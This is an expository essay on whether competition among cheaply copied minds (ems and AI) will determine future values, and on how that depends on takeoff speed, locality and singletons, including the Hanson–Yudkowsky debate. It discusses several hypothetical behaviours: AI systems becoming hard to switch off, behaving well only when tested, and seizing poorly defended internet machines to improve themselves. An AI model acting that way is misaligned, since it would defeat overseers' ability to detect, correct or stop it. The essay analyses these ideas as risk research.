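# Selection among copyable minds and its dependence on a gradual, multipolar AI takeoff

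## What the selection argument claims and the terms it uses

The selection argument holds that once minds that run as software are cheap to copy, competition among the copies will do much more in the long run to determine which values prevail than the design of any single mind. The economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) set out an early version for software copies of human brains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) extended it to artificial intelligence, and Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) presented a version about AI alone. The argument matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, because if the argument is right, even a well-aligned system could lose out to less scrupulous rivals.

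In its plainest form it has five steps:

1. Minds become software, so that making another one costs little more than the hardware it runs on.
2. The copies compete for what they need to keep running and to make more copies: computing power, energy, paid work.
3. The kinds of mind that are best at getting these things, and at turning them into further copies, multiply faster than the rest.
4. Copies inherit values along with skills, so whatever values go with fast multiplication come to dominate.
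5. The values that someone built into any one early mind therefore matter little in the long run, unless they happened to be the competitive ones.

Selection can produce a result that nobody wants. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The paper gives the rise of farming as a precedent. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the hunter-gatherers they displaced.

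Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "dominate" in the fourth step. The less competitive minds may lose their resources and die out, or they may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth shrinks toward zero. Hanson's 1994 paper describes the milder outcome, in which people who decline to copy themselves could grow richer every year and still leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". Bostrom considers even this a disaster, because the competitive minds would use up space, sunlight and matter that others could have put to better purposes.

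### Ems, and what carries over to AI

Hanson worked the argument out for what he first called uploads and later called ems, short for whole-brain emulations. To make an em, engineers would take a brain apart, record the state and connections of each small unit (a cell, say, or a synapse), and run a model of the whole on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the em should act as the original person would have. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which requires knowing the language it was written in but very little about how the program works. The case appealed to him in 1994 because he could assume human-level software without assuming that anyone understood intelligence. He could also apply ordinary labor economics, since the workers would still be people of a sort.

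Hanson gives the example of an em who practises contract law and is neutral about having more of herself around. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she might agree if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until the wage for contract law has fallen to the lowest she will accept. A few ems who think this way are enough to lower the wage for the whole trade, provided they cannot conspire to hold it up. Eventually a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of whichever em would work for least, and her attitudes to work, leisure and death have spread with her. In a later passage, which the blog Marginal Revolution quoted under the title *The next step in evolution?*, he imagines investors making trillions of copies of dozens of people and then selecting again among trillions of ways to adjust each one.

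The 1994 paper applies the argument to uploads but not to AI. Hanson thought that human-level AI, or the ability to redesign emulated brains, would end the upload era, and that many of his conclusions might then no longer hold. Bostrom briefly extended the argument to AI ten years later, writing that "Uploads (and artificial intelligences) could reproduce virtually instantaneously" and that, since a copy needs no time to grow up, their numbers might double in days or less. Hendrycks's version concerns only AI. Companies and armed forces adopt whichever AI agents work best, and agents under loose constraints have more options than agents under strict ones, so the loosely constrained agents spread. Hendrycks states the fifth step of the argument explicitly, claiming that even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them, and the intentions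 behind the original designs will soon be irrelevant.

The parts of the reasoning that rely on exact copying, saved states and variable speed carry over from ems to AI. Both kinds of mind are software, so either can be copied exactly, and the copy arrives already trained. An operator can also save either kind at a given moment and restart it from there as often as the hardware allows. Both run faster on faster machines. One of Hanson's illustrations has an em in a body seven millimeters tall, thinking and moving about 260 times faster than a person.

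These features can work against selection as well as for it. Assadi lists duplication and the ability to reset a system to an earlier state among the reasons a civilization with advanced AI might keep its values fixed: the systems need not die and be replaced by successors who disagree with them, and if their goals drift, someone can restore an older version. Bostrom had earlier granted that checking each copy against the original would remove accidental changes, but he pointed out that this does nothing about variation present from the start. If a few members of the first population already want to multiply regardless of the consequences, accurate copying preserves that desire too.

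An em begins as a particular person, so early selection among ems can only pick from the range of values that humans already have. An AI system's values instead come from its training and from the goals its owners give it. AI lineages also have less continuity between generations. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, notes that an advanced AI may design successors that, after a single generation, have little in common with it. Harris adds that humans, for now, control the computing power and so decide which lineages continue.

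One objection to Hendrycks relies on this kind of human control. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, and that selection by people with foresight need not favor selfish traits. Dog breeders, for example, select strongly, and often for docility. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's worry about AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. Their objection therefore depends on the expectation that humans will keep choosing which systems to copy, and that competition among those humans will not distort the choice.

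Hanson thinks the difference in starting points is smaller than it looks. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs his view, people will design AI systems to fit roles that humans now fill, and the systems will think and act roughly as humans do. Carlsmith replies that Hanson moves too quickly from training a system to fit the human economy to its having values like ours. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since a system can perform a role well for many reasons, and only some of them involve sharing the values of the people who used to perform it.

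### Who accepts the argument, and what they make of it

People who accept the mechanism disagree about how bad its results would be. Hanson is fairly relaxed about them. He says that ems who make many poor copies of themselves show that they prefer this to making one rich copy, much as parents accept the expense of children. Bostrom's worst case is a society of enormous wealth and technical skill in which no one is conscious, because consciousness gave no competitive advantage. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's guide to part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sets that prospect beside a passage in which Hanson criticizes other people's hasty distaste for a future of emulations. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge traces human values themselves to Malthusian competition, in which population grows until income falls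 to the cost of staying alive. Millidge argues that if such competition produced creatures like us, a model in which it can only destroy what we care about is mistaken somewhere.

Hanson also argues more broadly that competition and economic change will alter human values beyond recognition, whether or not anyone builds AI. Carlsmith supposes, for the sake of argument, that this is right, but draws the opposite practical lesson. If unguided change would lead to a future we would find worthless even on reflection, people who care about the future have a reason to exert more control over it, even though that is uncomfortable.

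The best-known opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a single system to pull so far ahead that no population of rivals is left for selection to act on. He and Hanson argued the point at length in 2008 and still disagree. When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book in 2025, Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) took issue with it the same day. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) raises a different complication, arguing that related copies may band together into groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for the whole. The competitors in the second step would then be groups of copies, and there might be few of them.

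In the blog post *Intelligence or Evolution?*, Ramana Kumar asks the general question of whether the future will be better explained by what someone wanted or by what selective forces favored. Kumar is undecided, but points out that the answer affects what is worth working on now. People who expect intelligence to explain the outcome have reason to study how to build one agent with the right goals, while those who expect evolution to explain it would do better to study bargaining, institutions and global coordination.

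### Speed, locality and the number of powers

The AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Discussions of the selection argument often depend on whether the takeoff will be "fast" or "slow", but people use these two words for three separate matters.

- *Speed* is calendar time: whether the takeoff lasts days, years or decades.
- *Locality* concerns where the growth happens. In a local takeoff one project or system outgrows the rest of the world combined. In an economy-wide takeoff many actors grow together by trading, copying and learning from one another.
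- *The number of powers* describes how things stand at the end. There may be one power that can overrule everyone else, or several of comparable strength.

A takeoff's speed, its spread, and the number of powers it leaves can each vary while the other two stay fixed. Suppose a takeoff lasts thirty years, spreads across many firms and countries, and leaves several powers standing. A much faster takeoff could have the same spread and leave as many powers. In the world Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, the economy may double every few weeks, compared with about every 23 years at 3 percent annual growth. But that growth is spread across a whole economy of competing ems and firms, and nothing about it forces the number of powers down to one.

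In a version of the base case that changes only the locality, one company compounds a modest advantage over the same thirty years until it produces more than everyone else combined. Its rivals fall behind in output but remain independent because it cannot break their defenses. In a version that changes only the number of powers, growth is still gradual and widely shared, but governments merge step by step into a world authority with the means to enforce its laws.

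Economic statistics add to the confusion. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times today's rate. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expects growth of around 5 percent a year until everybody dies within seconds. The takeoff he expects is fast and local, and it would be over before world output showed anything unusual.

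Calendar time may matter less to the selection argument than the debate over "fast" and "slow" takeoffs suggests. Selection needs generations, as Hendrycks stresses, and software could go through a great many of them in a year. But a fast takeoff could leave the leader without competitors. This risk depends on how long the takeoff lasts relative to the leader's lead time, which is the time the nearest rival needs to reach the leader's present ability. A six-month lead matters little in a takeoff that lasts thirty years, but a takeoff that lasts six weeks would end before the rival reached the ability the leader had at the start.

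*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. The definition is deliberately broad. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could qualify, and so could a moral code if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it on one another. A singleton may contain great variety, as a liberal state does. A technological breakthrough could produce one, but so could treaties or a gradual convergence of values, so the number of powers needs its own heading. A *multipolar* world has several powers of comparable strength, none of which can overrule the rest.

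Bostrom thinks that only a singleton could control selection. If one country taxes its most ruthlessly productive minds to protect the others, it grows more slowly than countries that don't, and selection resumes among countries. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can impose the tax without being outcompeted.

It is less clear that selection must occur whenever there is no singleton. Assadi names strong defensive advantage as another way to avoid it, because a power that no one can conquer may ignore competitive pressure. A commenter on Kumar's post argues that superintelligent systems would protect their goals with error-correcting codes, so a handful of them could fight over the universe without their values evolving. Another commenter replies that protection against copying errors does not guarantee that a system's goals will stay the same as its reasoning improves.

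As its defenders usually present it, the selection argument assumes many comparable actors, growth that lets rivals keep up with the leader, and values that give way under competition. Which of these conditions are necessary, and would all three together be sufficient?

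## How competition among copies would change values

The selection argument uses economics to explain why copying would continue until pay is very low, and evolutionary theory to explain why low pay and unequal copying would change what most minds want.

### Why copying lowers wages

The contract lawyer in Hanson's example agreed to a copy that somebody else paid for, but Hanson points out that no one else has to pay. A copy can borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan from its earnings. The em population can therefore grow as fast as factories can build the hardware and lenders can finance it.

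Hanson describes two points at which copying might stop. One is a limit of values, where no capable em thinks another copy is worth making at the current wage. The other is subsistence, where cutting living standards further would make ems too unproductive to earn even the reduced standard. He expects copying to continue past the limit of values, because the ems who will accept less will keep copying themselves.

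In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, Hanson breaks the resulting wage into three parts: the cost of buying and running the hardware, the copy's share of the original's training cost, and a premium just large enough to attract a second capable em to the job. As a lineage (a mind together with its copies and their successors) grows, the training share shrinks and the wage comes to cover mostly hardware. If training costs $1 million and 10,000 copies share it, each has to recover only $100 over its working life.

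The premium for a second em shows that the result depends on rivalry. Although Hanson assumes that ems cannot conspire over wages, he notes in the 1994 essay that a family of copies might centralize its copying decisions to control its price. He also accepts that minimum-wage laws could keep em wages higher. But he expected that a ban on uploading in one country would only delay it unless there was a world government or a strong treaty, and a wage floor in one country would face the same difficulty.

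Bostrom concludes that incomes would be low because the population of copies could grow faster than the economy. Average income rises only while output grows faster than population. A population that doubled every week would multiply about 4.5 quadrillion times in a year, and no economy could keep pace. Even expanding into space at the speed of light would increase resources only in proportion to roughly the square of time, so an exponentially growing population would soon outgrow them. A government that guaranteed every em an income and let them copy freely would go bankrupt.

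According to Bostrom, humans have escaped this trap for two centuries because most people don't want as many children as possible and because pregnancy and childhood take years. Even so, some human values multiply faster than others. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, have averaged about nine children per woman.

If AI systems are paid no wage, their owner makes the decision that the em made for herself, and runs another instance whenever its work will bring in more than the cost of hardware and electricity. Competition among owners pushes the price of that work toward this cost. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to human pay. If AI can replace people in every task while some essential input remains scarce, human wages could fall below what a person needs to survive.

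Wages need not fall at once. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models a period in which computers do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage. This makes the remaining human work more valuable, so wages rise. Wages fall later, when computers take over most jobs and the effect of replacing workers outweighs this gain. Rising wages early on would therefore be weak evidence against low wages later.

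### Which minds would multiply

When wages fall, the mix of values changes, as it did among the contract lawyers, because minds differ in the lowest wage they will accept. Hanson expects lenders to speed up this change by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, since such people would be the most likely to repay.

Over many rounds of copying, Hanson expects the winners to be lineages that earn the highest long-term return on all their spending, including spending on leisure. Ems who are reluctant to copy themselves lose ground, while those who do it just for company grow in number for a while, then lose both numbers and wealth. Rest survives where it improves work enough to make up for the lost time. Aversion to death does badly because it leads ems to refuse risky jobs, which can be taken by ems who think losing a short-lived copy is about as bad as forgetting a drunken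 party. The wish for children also does badly, since raising a young mind costs far more than copying an adult. In Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, most ems are temporary copies that run for one short task.

A 2016 critique at Econlib accepts that this selection would happen but argues that Hanson underestimates it. *The Age of Em* often infers what ems would do from what humans do, yet it also holds that nearly all ems would be copied from a tiny, hand-picked group. Employers might choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, in which case much of the book's social detail would be nearly the opposite of what happened. This is a good objection to the social detail, but it strengthens the case for selection.

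Bostrom describes two bad outcomes. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", workers remain conscious but spend their lives on dull, repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humor, love, games and art helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help future minds multiply.

In "The Mindless Outsourcers", ems first buy arithmetic from a specialist module, then rent language skills, and eventually let certified executive modules make decisions about their personal lives. Standard modules spread because they work together more easily, and ems who keep doing these things themselves lose business to those who outsource them. The process could end in Bostrom's worst case, in which none of the modules is conscious. Bostrom concedes that bundles of modules about the size of a human mind may be the most efficient, for instance if a mathematics module works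 well only with a language module fitted to it. He wants to undermine the assumption that evolution will keep producing things we value, and does not predict either ending.

Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as displays of ability, like a peacock's tail. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and ems would reproduce without mates. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly could also certify its abilities with fewer resources than any display would take. Some displays would be no loss, such as the potlatch ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

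He uses the term *eudaemonic* for agents that stay conscious and keep such interests. If property rights were well enforced, these agents might keep what they own and be outcompeted only in the milder sense that their share of the whole would shrink. But more productive rivals might rob them or bend the law against them, and even with perfect enforcement would probably reach unclaimed resources first. The eudaemonic agents' own values might also drift. Many people might want eudaemonic minds to exist in the far future, but each would see that one person's contribution makes almost no difference and would spend the money on something else. Bostrom's remedy is to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds, a policy he thinks only a singleton could sustain.

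### Measuring the selection of values

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates two ways in which the average of a trait can change between generations. Applied to values, it has this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here *z* measures how strongly a mind holds some value, such as willingness to run for one task and then stop. The mind's fitness, *w*, is the number of copies or successors it contributes to the next generation, counting itself if it keeps running, and *w̄* is the average fitness. *Δz* is the average *z* of a mind's successors minus the mind's own *z*. *Δz̄*, on the left, is the change in the population's average *z*.

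The covariance term, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures selection. It is positive if minds that hold the value more strongly tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The other term measures transmission. It is the average change in the value between minds and their successors, weighted by number of successors, and it includes changes from copying errors, learning, retraining and deliberate redesign. A population's values can therefore change through transmission without any competition.

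The selection term is zero if all the minds hold the value equally strongly, because a constant has zero covariance with any variable. A trillion copies of one mind could compete fiercely for hardware without any selection among values, as long as the copies stayed alike.

The term is also zero if one authority allots all copying without regard to values, for instance by giving every mind exactly one successor. An authority that instead copies the minds it likes best creates a covariance, as the dog breeders in the previous section did, but its own preferences set the direction and strength of selection.

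For a worked example, suppose that 1 percent of minds hold a value that lets them leave 1 percent more copies per generation than the rest. Copying is exact, so the transmission term is zero. If *p* is the share of minds that hold the value and *s* is their advantage, the equation reduces to:

Δp = s × p × (1 − p) / (1 + s × p)

The share grows by about a hundredth of a percentage point in the first generation. Growth is fastest, at about a quarter of a point per generation, when holders are about half the population, and it slows again when few non-holders remain. The ratio of holders to non-holders rises by a factor of 1.01 each generation. For holders to go from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent, that ratio has to increase 9,801-fold, which takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.01, or about 924 generations.

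| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | If a generation is a week | If a generation is 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,195 | 176 years | 230,000 years |
| 1% | 924 | 18 years | 23,000 years |
| 10% | 97 | 2 years | 2,400 years |

Starting out rare does little to stop a value that spreads this way. If one mind in a million holds it at first, a 1 percent advantage takes it to 99 percent in about 1,850 generations, twice as long as from a starting share of 1 percent. Small losses in transmission do far more to stop it. If 1 percent of the holders' copies lose the value each generation, the advantage disappears, because 1.01 × 0.99 is slightly less than 1.

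For the selection term to reshape values, then, five things have to be true:

1. *There are several independent lineages.* At least two groups of minds have their own resources and last long enough to compete.
2. *Their values differ, and the differences are heritable.* Copies and successors mostly keep what their predecessors wanted.
3. *Values affect growth.* Holding one value instead of another leads a lineage to acquire more hardware or to make more copies with it.
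4. *Nobody has common control of copying.* No authority can fix how many copies each lineage gets, or reverse the results of competition.
5. *There are enough generations.* The smaller the advantage, the more rounds of copying and replacement it needs.

The list requires several lineages, whereas defenders of the argument usually assume many. Two are enough for a covariance, but with only a few, the covariance may have little to do with values. For example, if one company's AI spreads because the company owns the best chips, the AI's values spread with it, whatever they are. In an appendix, Hendrycks excludes such cases by requiring that the trait itself cause part of the difference in propagation. Where it doesn't, competition has not selected the values that help an AI spread, and the choices of whoever designed the winning system matter a great deal.

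### How demanding the conditions are

Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) replies to Perry Metzger, who had claimed that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asks how strong that pressure is. Companies compete and sometimes spin off new companies, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, because much of a company's character comes from its senior officers, who cannot be copied. If the resemblance is gone after four generations, selection cannot accumulate over more than four. DNA replicates accurately enough for a gene with a 3 percent advantage to spread over 768 generations, after which another gene that depends on it can arise.

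Self-copying nanodevices, by contrast, might vary too little for selection to have much effect. Their makers could encrypt the building instructions so that any error would scramble all of them, leaving almost no variation among working copies. An inheritable fault in assembly might let one device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, but so small a difference would produce almost no covariance. The devices would also run out of matter within a few generations, and selection would then stop unless deaths kept freeing resources for new copies. Selection could continue more easily in an em economy, because copies that cannot pay for their hardware lose it to others.

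Yudkowsky lists seven conditions that he says together produce enough cumulative selection to build complex adaptations: replication, substantial variation in traits, substantial variation in reproduction, a lasting correlation between traits and reproduction, faithful inheritance over long periods, frequent replacement of a large part of the population, and many repetitions of the process.

A commenter on the post answered that some important results don't need complex adaptations. If one nanodevice loses the circuit that makes it stop copying, a single round of selection is enough for its descendants to overrun everything. The reply also applies to Hanson's selection argument, which needs competition only to sort among values that people already have. The advantage in his example is also far more than 1 percent, since the lawyer who will work for the least takes a large part of the trade.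 Yudkowsky's conditions are a better test of the claim that competition would go on to create values nobody holds today.

### The version about AI

Hendrycks argues that AI development will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants propagate faster than others. He expects many AI systems because progress is likely to be gradual, because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them, and because varied groups tend to make better decisions than a single system. Later systems can resemble earlier ones without being exact copies, since developers reuse architectures and training data, and one AI can learn by imitating another.

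Hendrycks illustrates differences in propagation with two AI systems that do the same job. An operator can easily switch off the first, while the second has become part of the company's daily operations. The second is more likely to still be running next year, even if it has no wish to survive. An AI that only appears useful can spread in the same way as one that is useful. Hendrycks also sees a historical trend toward AI systems that are far more capable but that their developers understand less well. The chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, while later systems learned for themselves.

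Hendrycks contrasts this with a hopeful story about a fictional laboratory, OpenMind, that discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence. Its trustworthy researchers make the algorithm safe and sell it cheaply enough that nobody else develops a rival, so their intentions shape nearly every advanced AI. In terms of the list above, there is only one lineage. He thinks this is highly improbable, though he accepts that unprecedented global coordination could also prevent the competition that selection depends on.

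Hendrycks regards selection as certain if the three conditions hold, and only its strength as open. Its strength depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how many different ones there are, and how hard their owners compete. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objects that he reaches extreme conclusions by verbal argument when he could have used the many formal models in biology and economics. This matters because the three conditions alone don't determine the size of the advantage, and in the worked example a tenfold change in the advantage changes the waiting time about tenfold. Harris's 2026 paper on self-designing AI addresses the mathematics.

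In the main published reply, which draws on dog breeding, Boudry and Friederich also say that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. They argue that Lewontin's conditions are broad enough to cover breeding, but the expectation of selfish results comes from blind selection in the wild. Hendrycks had set this distinction aside, arguing that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices have the same effect as natural selection.

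Boudry and Friederich respond with the example of aviation, where airlines compete hard and flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, and neglecting it can badly hurt an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Hendrycks cites aviation too, but credits the regulator that certifies aircraft designs. The two explanations are compatible, and both involve people who can recognize an unsafe airline. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works.

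Buyers and regulators can select only on what they detect. Hendrycks observes that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people restrain themselves when they expect to be caught. An AI could likewise behave well when tested. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a reason to hide selfish aims must already have them. For natural selection to have produced those aims, they argue, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without prompting the designers to select against it. Their reply undermines the claim that selection would produce the first selfish aims, but it gives less reason to think that tests would stop such aims from spreading once something else, such as a flaw in training, had produced them.

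The two sides disagree about the sign of the covariance. Hendrycks expects ruthless systems to be copied more, while Boudry and Friederich think docile ones may be. If docile systems are copied more, the outcome is much better for humans, but competition for customers still determines which values spread. Their reply is therefore a stronger objection to Hendrycks's pessimism than to the selection argument itself.

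### What competitive minds would want

If competition decides which values spread, we should be able to predict some of those values. Hanson attempted this in "Evolved Desires", a December 2008 post from his debate with Yudkowsky. A parent in a sexual species shares only half its genes with each child, so selection leads it to value resources for the next generation half as much as resources for itself. A mind that copies itself exactly has no such reason to discount the future, and Hanson thinks this patience could give asexual lineages a substantial advantage.

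He also distinguishes risks to a copy from risks to its lineage. An evolved mind should be indifferent to a contest in which one copy wins what another loses, since the lineage comes out even, but very cautious about risks that strike all the copies together. Suppose a lineage can repeatedly stake everything on a gamble that triples its resources or cuts them to a fifth, with equal odds. Each round gains 60 percent on average. But one win and one loss leave the lineage with three-fifths of what it had, so after ten of each it has about 0.6 percent of its original resources. Most lineages that keep gambling dwindle, while a few become enormous.

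In Hanson's general formula, a lineage's final success depends on the product of its *r*'s, where *r* is the factor by which its resources grow in each period. For a wide range of attitudes to that product, the best policy over many independent periods is to maximize the expected logarithm of *r* in each one. Minds that follow this policy avoid gambles that could ruin them.

Shulman argued that evolved minds would be risk-neutral and therefore dangerous. Because the resources within reach are finite, a lineage that wants the largest possible share would value a 1 percent chance of taking the whole solar system as much as a peaceful division among a hundred lineages. Hanson replied that a battle for the solar system would be only one of many occasions on which a lineage could die out, and that no mind could have evolved a special attitude to a final battle, because its ancestors had never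 been through one.

Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion about values. He argued that, in repeated choices of this kind, a mind that ultimately wants to maximize the number of its copies behaves the same way as one that wants to maximize the logarithm of that number. Selection can act only on differences in behavior, so it would favor neither. Shulman made the related point that a foresighted mind that wants reproductive success can adopt whatever policy suits its situation without waiting for mutation and selection.

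Many AI theorists expect "instrumental convergence", meaning that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to protect itself and gather resources. If they are right, capable agents with very different goals might compete in much the same way. Their values would then have less effect on their growth, and selection would favor some goals over others less strongly. Boudry thinks this expectation rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected (*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Quillette, 2026).

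Hanson wrote that, to a first approximation, the future will be either a singleton or a competition among powers that each choose how to perpetuate themselves. He offered his analysis only for the competitive case, where selection can help predict what creatures want. This division is rougher than the list of premises, since a singleton may let its members compete, and rival powers may hold values that don't affect their growth. But the division makes it very important whether any rivals would survive the arrival of advanced AI, which he and Yudkowsky were disputing in the same exchange.

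## The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute over local and economy-wide growth

The selection argument depends on there being rivals. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky spent several weeks on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared, arguing about whether advanced AI would leave any rivals.

Hanson (2008), in *Friendly Teams*, used the engineer Doug Engelbart as a precedent. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and he went on to lead a skilled team that tried it. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, videoconferencing and early versions of email and the web. If tools that improve tools could carry one small group past everyone else, Engelbart's group looked well placed, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large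 community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse cannot create better mice by itself, and that the outcome might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that somebody should work on making it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

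### Yudkowsky's model: a mind that improves its own improving

Yudkowsky thinks of progress as search. Evolution searches among genes for ones that spread, and engineers search among designs for ones that work. In both cases the searcher has stayed much the same while its products improved. Cats did not improve the evolutionary process that produced them, and people went from farming to physics with roughly the same brains. Yudkowsky calls the part that stays fixed the protected level. A few inventions have affected it. Sex changed how evolution works, and writing and science changed how people think, though neither changed the brain's underlying design.

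*Recursive self-improvement* would remove the protected level. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary engineering problem, except that the AI itself uses such a method. If the AI finds a better method, it can install it in itself and then work on the next problem with a better mind.

Yudkowsky compares this to a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*, and reaches $30 after three years. If the owner reinvests the interest in more bonds, the total grows in proportion to its current size, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives the exponential curve *y* = e^(*mt*). Human technology has grown exponentially or faster even though human brains stayed the same. If technology starts to improve brains too, he expects the curve to bend upward again.

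Self-improvement might also stall. Whether a nuclear pile sustains a reaction depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. When Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago first sustained a reaction in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the radiation doubled every two minutes. If *k* had been 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky uses *k* loosely for the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. He gives the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code, where *k* is below 1. If the first round makes the compiler 20 percent faster and each later round adds a fifth of the previous gain, the total gain goes from 20 to 24 to 24.8 percent and never passes 25.

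EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, came closer. It worked from rules of thumb, some of which could rewrite other rules or themselves, and it became champion at a war game without having played a human before. Then its improvements stopped leading to new ones. Yudkowsky concludes that a self-improving AI will either flatline or "foom", his word for a sudden, enormous rise in ability. For the AI to improve at a pace people could follow, diminishing returns would have to offset the feedback almost exactly. He calls this narrow possibility the soft-takeoff keyhole.

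A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. Let *y* be an AI's ability, starting at 1, and let it grow at the rate

d*y*/d*t* = *c* × *y*^*a*

where *c* is the initial growth rate and *a* measures how strongly present ability speeds up further growth. If *c* is 3 percent a year, ability grows as follows:

| Feedback (*a*) | Ability after 50 years | Ability after 100 years |
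|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 16 | no finite value after year 67 |

Only *a* = 1 gives steady exponential growth, which supports Yudkowsky's point about the keyhole. But with weaker feedback, growth continues at a falling percentage rate, an outcome that the choice between flatline and foom leaves out. The value of *c* also matters. If a mind ran a thousand times faster and nothing else slowed it, it would go through each curve in a thousandth of the time, so even the weakest feedback in the table would multiply its ability sixfold in about five weeks. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving such equations. He used them to explain why he did not expect past trends to continue.

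Yudkowsky's evidence for strong feedback comes from evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and evolution did not need ten times as long for each further step toward *Homo sapiens*. He infers that better brain designs did not become harder to find on the way up to human intelligence. Since human thinking has so many visible flaws, he sees no reason why they should start becoming harder to find at exactly that level. Hanson answered that the size ratio is far from enough to show this, and that noticing a flaw is much easier than knowing how to fix it. He could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. This seems a fair objection, because the flaws show only that better minds are possible, and the growth argument also depends on finding them quickly.

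Yudkowsky also expected sudden gains from hardware. He imagined an AI that would need another fifty years to make the changes it had already planned. If it rented a lot of computing power or took over poorly defended machines on the internet, each later improvement would run on far more hardware and be more likely to lead to others. A slow AI could pass the threshold this way without any new insight.

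### Hanson's model: accumulated content that leaks

Hanson also expects growth to speed up enormously. He sees history as a few long periods of steady growth, separated by rare jumps to a faster rate. The jumps came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Hanson estimated from their sizes and spacing that the next jump would take a few years at most and leave an economy that doubles in a week to a month. Even doubling monthly, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. He put the chance that the pattern would not roughly continue at between a quarter and a half.

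Hanson doubts that one project could have most of this growth to itself, partly because he thinks minds are good at things mainly because they contain many useful details, which he calls content. He thinks their overall design, or architecture, matters less. Lenat similarly concluded from EURISKO that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. He then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson defended Cyc against Yudkowsky, who considered it hopeless.

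In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. The land under New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organized the city, yet nobody fully understands why it works so well. No one expects a genius to discover a deep theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to conquer the world. A city works well because many of its details are right, and Hanson thinks the same is true of a mind.

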